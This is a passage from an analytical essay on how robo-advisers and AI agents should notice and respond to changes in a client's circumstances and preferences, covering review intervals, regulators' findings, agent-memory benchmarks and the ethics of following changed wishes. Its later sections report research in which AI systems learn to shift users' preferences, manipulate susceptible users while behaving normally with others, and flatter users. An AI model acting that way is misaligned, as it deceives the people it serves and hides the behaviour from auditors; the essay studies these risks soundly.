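Suppose that the client's right share of stocks wanders at random, so that the expected square of the gap between the held share and the right share grows by d² for every year since she last answered. After t years she is losing ½ × gamma × variance × d² × t a year. If the firm asks every T years, t averages T/2. Each round of asking costs c, measured as a fraction of the account and counting both her time and the firm's. The total is

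cost per year = ¼ × gamma × variance × d² × T + c / T

The first term grows with T and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = 2 × √(c / (gamma × variance × d²))

With a gamma of 4, the usual variance, and a right share that typically drifts by ten percentage points a year (d = 0.10), the best interval depends on the size of the account and the cost of asking.

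| Account | Best interval if asking costs $50 | Best interval if asking costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3.9 years | 15 months |
| $100,000 | 15 months | 5 months |
| $1,000,000 | 5 months | 6 weeks |

The 12-month and 36-month rules both fall within this range. For the client with $100,000 and a $50 cost of asking, asking every year costs a total of $82 a year, compared with $80 at the best interval and $114 if the firm asks every three years. For someone with $10,000, asking every three years costs less, at $26 a year compared with $53 for asking every year. A firm that can cut the cost of asking to $5 can afford to ask small savers about as often as a human adviser asks a client with ten times as much money, which is one of the better arguments for automating the job.

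Most real changes come as jumps. If one client in ten has an event each year that shifts her right share by 32 percentage points, the expected squared gap, averaged over all clients, again grows by about 0.01 a year, but the loss falls on a few people. A client with $100,000 in her account whose right share has shifted that far loses about $660 a year. She waits six months on average and loses $330 if the firm asks yearly, or eighteen months and about $1,000 if it asks every three years. In each year the other nine clients have nothing to report. With an event trigger, the firm would reach her quickly without bothering the other nine, so it is worth some effort to learn of events.

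*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) finds that a firm should not question its client constantly, even in a model where asking is no burden, because recent markets distort the answers. In the calculation above, by contrast, a lighter burden always leads the firm to ask more often, and with no burden it would ask constantly.

The client's true risk aversion in the model depends on her age, the state of the economy and personal shocks. The firm can observe the economy and knows her age, but it learns of the shocks only by asking. When it does ask, she overstates her risk aversion after a bad spell in the market and understates it after a good one. In simplified notation,

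stated gamma = true gamma × e^(−beta × average monthly surprise)

The surprise is the market's return minus its expected return, averaged over the months since the firm last asked, and beta measures how strongly she reacts to it. Suppose beta and her true gamma are both 4, and stocks have returned 12 percentage points less than expected over three months. The average surprise is −4 points a month, so she answers as if her gamma were 4.7. If stocks had instead returned 12 points more than expected, she would answer as if it were 3.4. The allocation formula would put 33% of her money in stocks after the bad quarter and 45% after the good one, when the right share was 39% both times.

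If the firm waits longer between questions, good and bad months cancel out and the client's answer is less biased, but the firm relies on an old profile for more of the time. Capponi and colleagues show that when a client has both biases and personal shocks, a single interval best balances the two problems, at least in a close approximation to their measure of error. That interval is longer if she reacts more strongly to markets or if markets are more volatile, and shorter if personal shocks are larger or more frequent. The firm should ask constantly if she has no bias, and never ask again if she has no personal shocks.

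The paper's charts assume a 5% chance of a personal shock each month and a stock market with 20% yearly volatility. With those values and a beta of 4, the approximation gives a best interval of about four months between the firm's questions to the client, and the firm's estimate of her risk tolerance is then off by 12% on average. Asking either monthly or yearly raises the average error to about 18%. But a 5% monthly chance means a shock every 20 months on average, and the shocks in the charts are large, which seems like a lot of upheaval for one person. If shocks come every eight years or so (1% a month), the same formula gives an interval of about eleven months, close to the yearly contact in Rule 3a-4.

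The benefit of longer gaps between questions depends heavily on the assumption that a client who last answered a year ago reacts to the whole year's returns. If she reacts mainly to last month's news, no matter when the firm last asked, longer gaps don't reduce the bias. The firm would then do better to ask several times and average the answers.

Some firms already discourage clients from changing their risk scores often. Capponi and colleagues quote guidance under which Wealthfront let clients change their score only once a month and encouraged anyone who attempted more than three changes in a year to try another investment manager. They also expect the bias to be worse when market events prompt the conversation, because people are then at their most exuberant or gloomy.

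This is a reason to treat facts and attitudes differently. A falling market may change how Denise feels about losses, but it does not change her answer when the firm asks whether she has a job. The firm can ask about facts as often as she will tolerate, and ask about attitudes less often or average her answers over time. In a recession, when markets fall and people lose work at the same time, it should check her income promptly and leave the risk questions for later.

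### What examiners found

The SEC's Division of Examinations checked whether robo-advisers did any of this and published the results on November 9, 2021 as *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice*. According to the law firm Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021), nearly every adviser examined received a deficiency letter, which lists problems for the firm to fix. Many firms did not test whether their platform's advice matched clients' objectives. Some had no adequate written policy for periodically asking clients whether their circumstances had changed, for example by having them retake the questionnaire.

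The staff also reviewed discretionary programs at more than two dozen advisers. Some firms that claimed the Rule 3a-4 safe harbor had not asked clients for updated information as the rule requires. Others did not give clients proper access to anyone who knew the account, and in some cases offered only technical support. Many advisers that recommended such programs did not know that a program might count as an unregistered investment company. The safe harbor is a weaker incentive as a result, because it can only influence firms that know they need it.

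A deficiency letter is not a finding that a firm broke the law, and the staff did not say how many firms had failed to update client profiles. Dechert objected that regulators were counting automation's strengths, such as consistency and scale, as failures to treat clients individually. It also thought that some of the staff's expectations required more coordination between compliance officers and programmers than was yet practical. The point about coordination may be fair for testing algorithms, but it is a weak defense for not asking clients a yearly question, which must be among the easiest parts of an adviser's job to automate.

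The figures for human advisers in Britain are better. In February 2024 the FCA asked 22 of the largest advice firms for seven years of data on the regular suitability reviews that clients had paid for. *Ongoing financial advice services* (2025) reports that the firms delivered about 83% of the reviews. In another 15% of cases, the client declined the review or never replied. In fewer than 2%, the firm made no attempt to deliver the review, and the FCA expected that the firm would probably owe the client compensation.

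The FCA warned that the 22 firms were not a representative sample, and a few could not readily supply data for every year. The 83% also counts every review that took place, regardless of quality. Even so, it contrasts sharply with the American findings. The British firms had promised a specific service and charged for it, so a missed review was easy to identify and potentially expensive. In most of the remaining cases, the client declined the review or did not respond. About four million people in the UK pay for ongoing advice, so if the 15% applied to all of them, around 600,000 reviews a year would be missed for this reason.

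### Do AI agents notice that a fact has changed?

An AI agent could avoid most of this asking. Denise's robo-adviser had access only to her deposits and withdrawals. An agent that handles her email and calendar would also have the wedding invitations, the redundancy letter and the correspondence with the divorce lawyer. If the SEC's reasoning about known events applied to such an agent, events would often trigger a profile review, because the agent would have a record of most of what happens to her. The law has not settled whether the firm behind the agent "knows" what is stored in the agent's memory.

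A system can also have a record of an event and fail to act on it. Earlier benchmarks of agent memory, such as LongMemEval (2025), mostly tested whether a system could retrieve a stored fact or handle a new statement that openly contradicted an old one. People seldom update their assistants that explicitly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user mentions something that makes an earlier fact obsolete without saying so. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the new remark affects a different fact. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, and the system has to infer that the user can't cycle for now. The two remarks appear among unrelated conversations, with up to 150,000 tokens in all, roughly the length of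 a long novel.

Chao and colleagues then tested each system in three ways. They asked it directly whether the old fact still held. They made a request that assumed the old fact was still true, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. They also made an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week, which the system could answer well only by using the new fact unprompted. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same fact and the second is for knock-on consequences.

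| System | Asked directly | Request assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 4% | 39% / 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 2% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68% |

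The systems did worst when the request contained an outdated assumption. In the simpler cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified changed facts 92% of the time, but it corrected users who assumed nothing had changed only 30% of the time. This matters for long-term delegation because a standing instruction can contain assumptions that become outdated. For example, "Book my usual hotel for the conference" depends on Denise still having the job that sends her there.

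Most add-on memory systems did not help much. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the existing ones, and found that its searches usually returned the new information. The problem began earlier, when the new information arrived. LightMem found the matching old entry about 60% of the time but marked only 3% of those entries for updating. Old and new facts then stayed in memory together, and the old one often ranked first.

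When a new fact arrives, CUPMem, the paper's own prototype, looks for older entries that the fact might affect, including entries on other topics, and marks each one as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. This raised a weak model's score from 9% to 68%. On ordinary requests, though, it scored only 32% and 43%, well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. An agent needs both to stop relying on old facts and to use new ones, and CUPMem was good at the first but much less good at the second.

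These scores come from models of spring 2026. Developers have since released much stronger ones, which may already score far higher. The design lesson should last longer, because it concerns when a system settles a conflict between two facts rather than how capable the system is. Similarly, a robo-adviser firm that files Denise's divorce papers without reopening her client profile has the information but will go on investing as before.

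*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) examines what makes a model rely on an old note. In one task, a calendar entry puts a meeting in Room B, while a stored memory puts it in Room A. The larger of the small models tested, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, almost always ignored the old note. But when the note had a newer date than the calendar entry and other changes also made it look more credible, the 8-billion-parameter model followed it in 94% to 100% of cases. A one-day difference in dates was enough to cause the jump in errors. The models read the dates correctly and relied on whichever source looked most recent. Clearly labeling the two sources removed the effect, and resolving the conflict before the information reached the models brought them all close to perfect accuracy.

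Models of this size are far weaker than those behind current commercial agents, and the tests used fixed text instead of a live calendar. The mistake could still easily arise in a product. Suppose an agent rewrites its notes as a new summary every month. "Denise earns $62,000" was true when she was 30, but after fifteen years of monthly summaries the note carries last month's date. An agent should store the date Denise last confirmed a fact separately from the date it last rewrote the note. Client profiles have the same weakness when a form arrives already filled in and the client clicks "no changes" without reading it.

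Researchers have started to test how assistants handle preferences as well as facts. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a test of whether an assistant follows a user's newer preference when an older one is also in memory. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) covers how people want an agent to interact with them, and treats these preferences as dependent on context and time as well as on the user. It inserts changes into long simulated histories to test whether the agent keeps up. Both benchmarks treat the newer preference as the right one to follow, but that is not always true for a client in the middle of a market crash.

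### When the client is silent

American rules mostly cover what happens to the firm when a client doesn't respond. According to a footnote in the SEC release, a firm keeps its safe harbor under Rule 3a-4 if it has tried all reasonable means of reaching a client and still learned nothing. The broker's record rule excuses a broker from obtaining information if the customer neglects, refuses or is unable to provide it. This is fair to the firms, which cannot force anyone to fill in a form. But the client's money stays in a portfolio based on answers she may have given twenty years ago.

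The FCA goes further, saying that a firm should consider whether the ongoing service is still in a client's interest if she persistently fails to engage. It listed as good practice a policy of no longer collecting the fee after a period of silence. Otherwise, a client with £100,000 who pays 0.5% a year would spend £500 annually on reviews that never happen. Stopping the fee also gives the firm less reason to let clients stay silent, since a firm that charges a percentage of assets would otherwise earn the same from a silent client as from an active one, and the silent one costs less to serve.

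Neither approach determines how the firm should invest for her in the meantime. But the firm does know her age without asking. Target-date funds, common in retirement saving, already use age by cutting the share of stocks as the planned retirement date approaches, whether or not the saver ever logs in. Such a fund would not have adjusted for Denise's job loss or divorce, but it would have reduced her risk before she stopped work at 66.

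Suppose a client's gamma was 2 when she last answered, and after years of silence the firm thinks it equally likely that her gamma is still 2 or has risen to 4. Under the allocation formula, the firm should act on the average gamma of 3 and hold 51% in stocks. Her expected loss is then 0.16% a year, compared with 0.48% if the firm leaves her at 77%, the allocation for a gamma of 2. The firm knows less the longer she is silent, which suggests that it should gradually reduce her risk when the possible change is toward greater caution.

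There are good reasons not to apply this mechanically. Many silent clients are presumably content, and someone who chose a stock-heavy portfolio at 30 because she would not touch the money for decades may be silent for that reason. Selling can also create a tax bill, and cutting her risk just after a crash locks in the loss. A modest change, on a schedule she accepted when she opened the account, avoids the worst of these problems. It also means she has agreed in advance to what the firm does when she is silent, rather than having the firm decide for her.

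An AI agent faces silence across many more decisions, and whether it treats an unanswered message as a yes or a no should depend on the decision. Suppose Denise, at 45, has not answered her agent for two months. It should keep paying the rent and the health insurance, because a lapse would be hard to undo and she could end up uninsured. It should hold off on the weekly share purchases and the deposit for the summer holiday, because it would be spending money she no longer has, and she can restart the purchases and book the trip later.

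Denise is more likely to reply if the agent asks fewer questions. If it sends forty a week, she will stop reading them and miss the one about her income. For each standing instruction, the agent could record when she last confirmed it and roughly estimate what an outdated version would cost her. It could then ask about the instructions for which the chance of being outdated, multiplied by that cost, is highest. A $15 subscription can run for years without a question, but the agent should ask about a $2,000 monthly transfer into a locked savings plan soon after the first sign that her salary has stopped. If she doesn't reply, it should reduce or pause the transfer until she does.

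## Which changes of mind a delegate should follow

When a client replies, the firm still has to decide how much weight to give her new answer. Suppose Denise's risk score falls from 8 out of 10 to 5. Her client profile records the same 5 whatever the cause. She may have lost her job or become more cautious for good, or she may be frightened by this week's market and feel differently by summer. The firm may also have caused the change, for instance by reordering the options on its form.

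The updating rules mostly treat a client's changes alike, whatever caused them. Under Rule 3a-4, for example, the firm must ask each year whether the client's situation or objectives have changed, but it doesn't have to find out why. The reason matters because a client who has lost a job should take less risk straight away, but one who has had a bad week may not need any change to the portfolio. If the form caused the client's answers to change, the firm should fix the form before changing the investments.

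### How much attitudes to risk change

People become more cautious with age, but slowly. *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) analyzed about 156,000 survey answers from the Netherlands and Germany. Willingness to take risks fell by about 0.023 standard deviations per year of age, in nearly a straight line until 65 and more slowly after that. Ten years of aging lowered it by about half the average gap between men and women. At 0.023 per year, a drop of one standard deviation takes about 43 years, so if Denise's answers fall that far in one year, the cause is probably something other than age.

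Surveys cannot easily separate the effect of aging from the effect of being born in a particular year, since a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. Dohmen and colleagues got around this by assuming that the survey year matters only through the state of the economy, which they measured by GDP growth. When they compared the same people over time, the decline in willingness to take risks was similar in Germany but smaller in the Netherlands. A meta-analysis by Ordali and Rapallini (2026), *Aging and financial risk-taking*, found that results depend largely on how researchers measure risk attitudes. In the survey-based studies, health and cognitive ability also explained a good part of the differences. Changed circumstances may therefore account for some of what looks like a change of taste with age.

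Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that risk preferences are persistent but only moderately stable. The review describes a person's risk preference as a distribution rather than a single number. The average can shift over the life cycle or after a shock such as an economic crisis, and emotion, stress or tiredness can move someone away from her average on any given day. Ideally, a delegate would follow the average and ignore the daily variation, but it sees only one answer at a time.

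Measures of risk preference are noisy. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 such measures from 579,114 people. For questions about how willing someone is to take risks, about 61% of the differences between people were real and the rest was random error, but for tasks in which people choose between gambles, only about 25% were real. The different types of measure were also barely correlated with each other, at around 0.1 or less.

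These figures imply that most changes in a client's answer to a single risk question are noise. Put the answers on a scale with a variance of 1, so that random error accounts for 0.39 of it each time. Suppose that answers given several years apart have a correlation of 0.5. Then

variance of the change = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.00

variance due to error = 2 × 0.39 = 0.78

On these assumptions, 78% of the variation in score changes is error. A longer form with a reliability of 0.81 would reduce this to about 57%. A firm that moves a client's money every time her score changes will mostly be reacting to error, so it should make only part of the change the new score implies, or ask her again first.

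Facts about Denise's life help the firm interpret her score. *Personal life events and individual risk preferences*, a study for the Dutch pension research network Netspar, examines marriage, parenthood and job changes. It suggests reassessing clients after such events, but calls for more research before anyone relies on the effects. If her score falls just after she has a child, the firm has a plausible reason to believe the new score.

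### What happens in a crash

Panic selling is the obvious example of a mood that passes, though the evidence is more mixed than the usual advice to stay calm suggests. *When Do Investors Freak Out?* (Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues, 2022) studied 298,556 households at a large US broker between 2003 and 2015. It counted a panic sale when a household's stock holdings lost at least 90% of their value within a month and sales accounted for at least half of the portfolio. About 9% of households did this at least once, and four-fifths of those did it only once.

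About 0.1% of households made such a sale in an ordinary month, compared with 0.31% in October 2008, the worst month. So around a third of that month's sales would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because someone was buying a house or paying for a divorce. An adviser who treated every large sale in October 2008 as panic would have been wrong fairly often.

Elkind and colleagues found that selling protected investors when markets were falling fast, but that many waited too long to buy back in. By the end of 2015, 30.9% of those who had sold had not returned to risky assets. Some had sold only that August, so the share who never return must be lower. Of those who did return, 58.5% were back within five months.

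When a frightened client sells her stocks, how long she stays out of the market matters more than the sale. Under the allocation formula, a client with a risk aversion (gamma) of 4 and $100,000 loses the equivalent of about $960 for each year she holds no stocks. She loses about $480 if she buys back in after six months, but $960 a year for twenty years if she stays out that long. An adviser may therefore help her more by carrying out her order and agreeing on a date to discuss buying back in than by arguing against the sale.

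Elkind and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict panic sales a month ahead. It caught 69.5% of the households that went on to panic sell and correctly cleared 81.5% of the others. But because panic sales are rare, most of its warnings would be false. Among 100,000 households in a month like October 2008, it would flag about 215 of the 309 that were going to sell, along with some 18,400 that were not. The network is accurate enough for deciding who gets a reassuring email, but far too inaccurate for deciding whose account to restrict.

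### Wishes that come from the interface

Robo-advisers can also change what clients choose. In a field experiment with a robo-adviser's clients, Hornuf, Merkle and Zeisberger (2024, *Nudging Investors towards Sustainability*) varied which kind of portfolio the form preselected. The share of clients who chose the sustainable portfolio was 23% when the conventional one was preselected and 36% when the sustainable one was.

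If the sustainable default pushed no one away from the sustainable option, 13 of every 36 clients who accepted that default would have chosen differently on the form with the conventional default. The firm cannot tell which clients these are, and it cannot find out what they really prefer by removing the sustainable default, because the conventional default influenced clients too.

A default can help clients. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) describes a ten-week investment experiment in which some participants only received advice, while for others the robo-adviser carried out its recommendations unless they overruled it, which worked better. *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that clients of a large German bank who adopted a robo-adviser took significantly more risk, and also diversified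 better and paid lower fees. Their portfolios don't show whether they had become more tolerant of risk or had always wanted more stocks and not known how to buy them sensibly.

In *The active construction of passive investors*, Hayes (2019) argues from ethnographic research that robo-advisers reshape their users by automating decisions and enforcing a principle of "don't do" toward the market. Ethnography cannot show how many clients change or by how much. But if Hayes is right, a firm should be careful about reading a client's long silence as contentment, because its own product led her to be silent.

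Clients sometimes change their risk profile because they want a product, even though the profile is supposed to determine which products they can buy. At the Chinese robo-adviser that Yan and colleagues studied, a client who tried to buy a fund above her risk category was reminded that it was too risky for her. To go ahead, she had to retake the survey and score higher. A client who does this may have reconsidered how much risk to take, or may just have learned which answers will let her buy the fund.

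### The case for following the latest instruction

A simple rule would avoid all this detective work. The latest instruction shows what the client wants, so the delegate should follow it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The latest instruction shows what the client wants now.
2. What she wants now should outweigh what she wanted before and what she will want later.
3. A delegate should do what its principal wants with her own money, within the law.

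Denise and Tom are invented clients of a robo-adviser. At 40, Denise tells it to sell everything after stocks have fallen 30%. Tom converts to Islam at 50 and asks it to sell his bond funds, because many Muslims hold that their faith forbids earning interest. In a third case, Denise asks to put half her savings into a single technology fund after an investing app has shown her other customers' best trades every morning for two months.

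The first premise holds best for Tom. He objects to earning interest in itself, and no forecast could show that he is mistaken. But he hasn't said what should replace the bonds. If he has $200,000 with 60% in stocks, moving the bond money into stocks would raise his loss in a 40% crash from $48,000 to $80,000. Nothing suggests that his faith has made him more willing to take risks. The firm should look for a replacement other than stocks that he can accept, such as sukuk, certificates that pay a share of the income from an asset instead of interest.

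Denise's order to sell in the crash is harder to interpret because selling is a means to an end, presumably protecting her retirement savings. In *Risk preferences and economic shocks*, Dorlöchter and Amann found that losing wealth had no significant effect on participants' risk preferences when their expectations about risk and return stayed fixed. This suggests that a crash may change what investors expect more than what they want. The firm can show Denise what happened after past crashes if she is selling because she believes stocks always keep falling after a 30% drop, but that history will not help much if she is selling because she cannot sleep.

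Denise does want the technology fund today, but she might have wanted something else if the app had shown her a different feed, so her instruction partly reflects what the app showed her.

The second premise fails for the crash if her fear passes in a few months, because she will have many more years in which to regret the sale. It holds for Tom, because only his self before 50 would disagree with the change. Waiting would help distinguish these two cases, since a conversion usually lasts longer than a panic. It does not help with the technology fund, because the feed continues every morning and her wish may last for years without becoming any more her own.

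The third premise holds up best because it does not depend on the client being wise. Denise owns the money and will live with the result, which is a strong reason to let her sell in a crash even if she is making a mistake. A client who can no longer understand her instructions raises a separate problem of authority. But ownership is a much weaker reason to follow a client's wish when the delegate produced that wish. A firm that talks Denise into buying a fund and then cites her instruction is close to acting on its own instruction.

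The rule therefore works better as a claim about who has the right to decide than as a claim about what the client wants. Even then, it needs an exception for wishes the delegate induced.

### Whose preferences should count?

Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a problem for the person herself. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person as something like a group of her past, present and future selves. Each self gives every outcome a value. To decide rationally, the person takes a weighted average of those values and picks the option that does best by that average. Pettigrew does not think rationality fixes one correct set of weights, so two people can reasonably differ in how much they defer to their past or future selves.

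Tom's case shows how this works. Say that his selves before 50 give keeping the bonds a value of 10 and selling them a 6, since selling is a minor nuisance to them. His selves from 50 onward give keeping them 0 and selling them 10. If p is the total weight on the earlier selves, then

keep = 10p

sell = 6p + 10 × (1 − p) = 10 − 4p

Keeping the bonds is the better choice only if p is above 0.71, which means Tom would have to give his earlier selves more than twice the weight of all the later ones. Few people would want that. In the crash, Denise's frightened self may value selling very highly, but it exists for only a few months and her later selves exist for decades, so their preferences prevail unless she gives the present a very large weight.

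The calculation assumes that one can compare values across selves on a common scale, which is controversial even for two people alive at the same time. Pettigrew lets the person choose her own weights, but a robo-adviser that chose them for her could justify almost anything by appealing to a future self who will be grateful.

L. A. Paul doubts that the person can always supply the values. *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that teach you something you could not have learned any other way and also change what you care about. Before the child arrives, you cannot know what being a parent will be like for you, so you cannot assign it a value and compare it with staying childless. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

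If that is right, better questionnaires cannot solve the problem, because Tom at 30 could not have said how he would want to invest as a believer at 50. His old answers are poor evidence of what he wants now, so the firm should ask him again from the beginning rather than treat his conversion as a deviation from his profile.

A lawyer might start from the client's interests instead of her preferences. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) argue that the designer of a fiduciary AI system should first assess the principal's best interests, then make the system loyal to them. They point to the prudent investor rule in trust law, under which a trustee follows an expert standard based on portfolio theory. Under this approach, an adviser could treat a client as if she were more patient than her choices suggest.

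The advice then depends heavily on how much patience the adviser adds. Suppose Denise, at 32, wants to withdraw $5,000 for a trip. If she leaves it invested at 4% a year after inflation, she will have about $18,200 at 65. Discounted at 6% a year, a rate that might describe how she actually behaves, that sum is worth $2,700 to her today, so she should take the trip. If the adviser instead uses 2%, a change Denise never sees, the sum is worth $9,500 and the advice is to leave the money invested.

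This has some merit when people regret their own impatience, as many do about saving for retirement. It is less useful in the other cases. The allocation formula has no term for patience, so a more patient Denise would not necessarily be braver in a market crash. Tom's objection to interest is unrelated to how long he is willing to wait.

### Warnings, delays, commitments and schedules

When a client changes her mind, a firm can warn her but obey at once, wait before acting, hold her to an earlier commitment, or follow a schedule that does not depend on her mood.

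A warning leaves the client in control and takes almost no effort to give. In an experiment with a mock robo-adviser, Jung tested two ways to reduce decision inertia, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of how it turned out. Participants made inertial choices 42.1% of the time without help, 27.4% with a warning and 29.8% with a highlighted default. But these were calm people repeating earlier choices, and a warning may do less for someone who is frightened. The firm can fairly warn Tom once about lower diversification.

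A cooling-off delay gives a client's mood time to pass. In a crisis, stocks may move by 4% on a typical day, so a delay of three trading days exposes her to a swing of around 7% (4% × √3) in either direction, or $7,000 on $100,000 of stocks. On average the delay costs her little, but a client who loses $7,000 while waiting will reasonably blame the firm. The delay is also wrong for anyone who needs the money. If Denise is selling to pay rent, the firm should ask one factual question and release what she needs.

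Denise can reduce both problems by agreeing to the delay in advance. At 30, in a quiet market, she could sign an instruction like this: "If I ask to sell more than a quarter of my stocks after a fall of 20% or more, wait a week and show me this instruction, unless I need the money to live on. If I still want to sell then, sell." The firm then acts on her own earlier judgment, and she can still sell. She should be free to cancel the instruction whenever markets are calm.

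People often cancel such commitments when they need them. Gargano and Rossi (2025), in *Set it and forget it*, studied an app that lets savers set automatic investment rules. The rules raised average savings, and unlike manual deposits, automatic ones did not chase recent returns. But users tended to switch rules on after strong returns and suspend them in downturns. A rule that a client can stop with one tap protects her from forgetting to invest, but does much less to protect her from stopping out of fear. But a rule he could never stop would have kept Tom in bonds for life. A week's delay is a compromise that suits decisions made out of fear better than those that follow a conversion.

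Target-date funds decide for the client, cutting stocks on a set schedule as she ages. The schedule makes sense even for someone whose attitude to risk never changes, although it looks like a prediction that people grow more cautious. A young worker owns her future pay as well as her savings, and steady pay is a bit like a bond. For example, a client with a gamma of 4 should hold 39% of everything she owns in stocks. If her savings and future pay together are always worth $500,000, she should hold $195,000 in stocks throughout.

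| Age | Savings | Value today of future pay | Share of savings in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | $200,000 | $300,000 | 96% |
| 60 | $400,000 | $100,000 | 48% |
| 65 | $500,000 | $0 | 39% |

She holds about $193,000 of stocks at every age, but that amount becomes a smaller share of her savings as they grow. The schedule adjusts for an expected change in circumstances and never for moods. But it also doesn't account for Tom's faith, and it is wrong for Denise at 45, because her future pay has just become much less certain.

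For an AI agent, how easily an action can be undone matters here, as it does when the client is silent. If Denise angrily orders the agent to cancel her health insurance, it might wait a day, but it should cancel a magazine subscription at once.

### When the agent can influence what its principal wants

None of these responses deals with the app's morning feed, where the delegate keeps shaping the wishes it then serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. In the standard model of sequential decisions, a system observes a state of the world, acts, and receives a reward from a fixed formula. The paper adds the person's "cognitive state", meaning her preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines how she scores each action, and the system's actions can change it.

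In the simplest example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob initially scores being shown them at −100, but if the system does it once, he becomes a believer and scores it at +100 from then on. In this example, the system shows him conspiracy theories for three steps, and doing nothing would score zero.

| Who judges | Score over three steps |
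|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because a converted Bob is easier to please. This happens even if the system has no hostility toward Bob and no commercial motive. Steering him for profit is a further problem.

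Long relationships make this worse. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with two possible sets of preferences, that if changing the person raises her average score in the long run, then changing her is optimal for a system with a long enough horizon. Suppose the change lowers her score by 100 points once and then raises each month's score by one point. The gains outweigh the loss after about eight and a half years, well within the life of Denise's account. An agent that aimed to keep her monthly ratings high might learn to soothe her worries about retirement instead of getting her to save more.

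Planning only one step ahead does not remove the incentive either. Short-sighted systems favor clickbait because they ignore the trust they will lose later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
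| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Rewards winning her over by any means |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Locks in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her to improve, and can still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Often allows little except doing nothing |
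| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version of her that could arise | Often allows only doing nothing |

Several of these objectives have rough counterparts in finance. A firm that never updates the client profile pursues the initial reward, and one that rewards its software for clients' current satisfaction pursues the real-time reward. A firm that treats a client as more patient than she is pursues a privileged reward.

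The last objective in the table is stricter than the others, but it permits some useful actions. Moving Denise to a cheaper but otherwise identical index fund is better for every version of her, cautious or bold. However, the bold version would object to cutting her stocks from 80% to 40%. An agent could act on its own when every version of her would benefit, and ask her about other changes.

We cannot tell from the numbers which influence is legitimate. The same −100 and +100 could describe a program that gets a reluctant saver to enjoy saving, which most people would call help. The model also needs a baseline in which the system does nothing, and Carroll and colleagues accept that designers may struggle to define one. The experiment with sustainable portfolios illustrates this difficulty. A form has to list its options in some order and with some default, so there may be no version of the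 client that the form hasn't influenced.

Later work has shown the incentive operating in trained models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate them and behaved normally with everyone else. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, and later said that an added training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed.

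The 2% result means that an audit using only typical invented clients would find nothing wrong. The auditor would have to include some who are lonely, confused or easily impressed.

### Where financial rules give no answer

The rules work reasonably well for Tom. To qualify for the safe harbor under Rule 3a-4, a program must let clients place reasonable restrictions on their accounts, such as naming securities it should not buy. Tom can therefore restrict his account without anyone having to decide whether his conversion is sincere or whether his younger self would have approved.

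The rules for advisers give less help in a crash. A firm owes Denise advice in her best interest, and Benthall and Shekman list the proper execution of instructions among an investment adviser's duties of loyalty. If her order to sell is a mistake, these duties conflict. The updating rules described earlier do not specify how long a fear must last before it counts as a new objective, or whether the firm may wait a week to find out. A firm that delays without her prior consent takes a legal risk, while one that sells at once and keeps a record of its warning is fairly safe, even if selling leaves her worse off.

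The largest gap concerns preferences that the adviser induced. ESMA's warning against inducing clients to change their profiles only helps if someone can detect the inducement. No rule covered so far specifies what a firm should do once a client sincerely holds a preference that the firm's own interface gave her. Reversing the preference would mean influencing her again, this time deliberately.

Firms can at least measure the influence. An AI agent could record what it showed Denise in the weeks before a major instruction, and tell her when a request closely follows its own prompts. The firm could also withhold a prompt from a random tenth of its users and compare their requests with everyone else's. If users who saw the prompt ask for the technology fund twice as often, the prompt caused about half of their requests for it, and the firm should stop treating those requests as good evidence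 of what its users want.

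## What authority is delegated, what the client keeps, and when it ends

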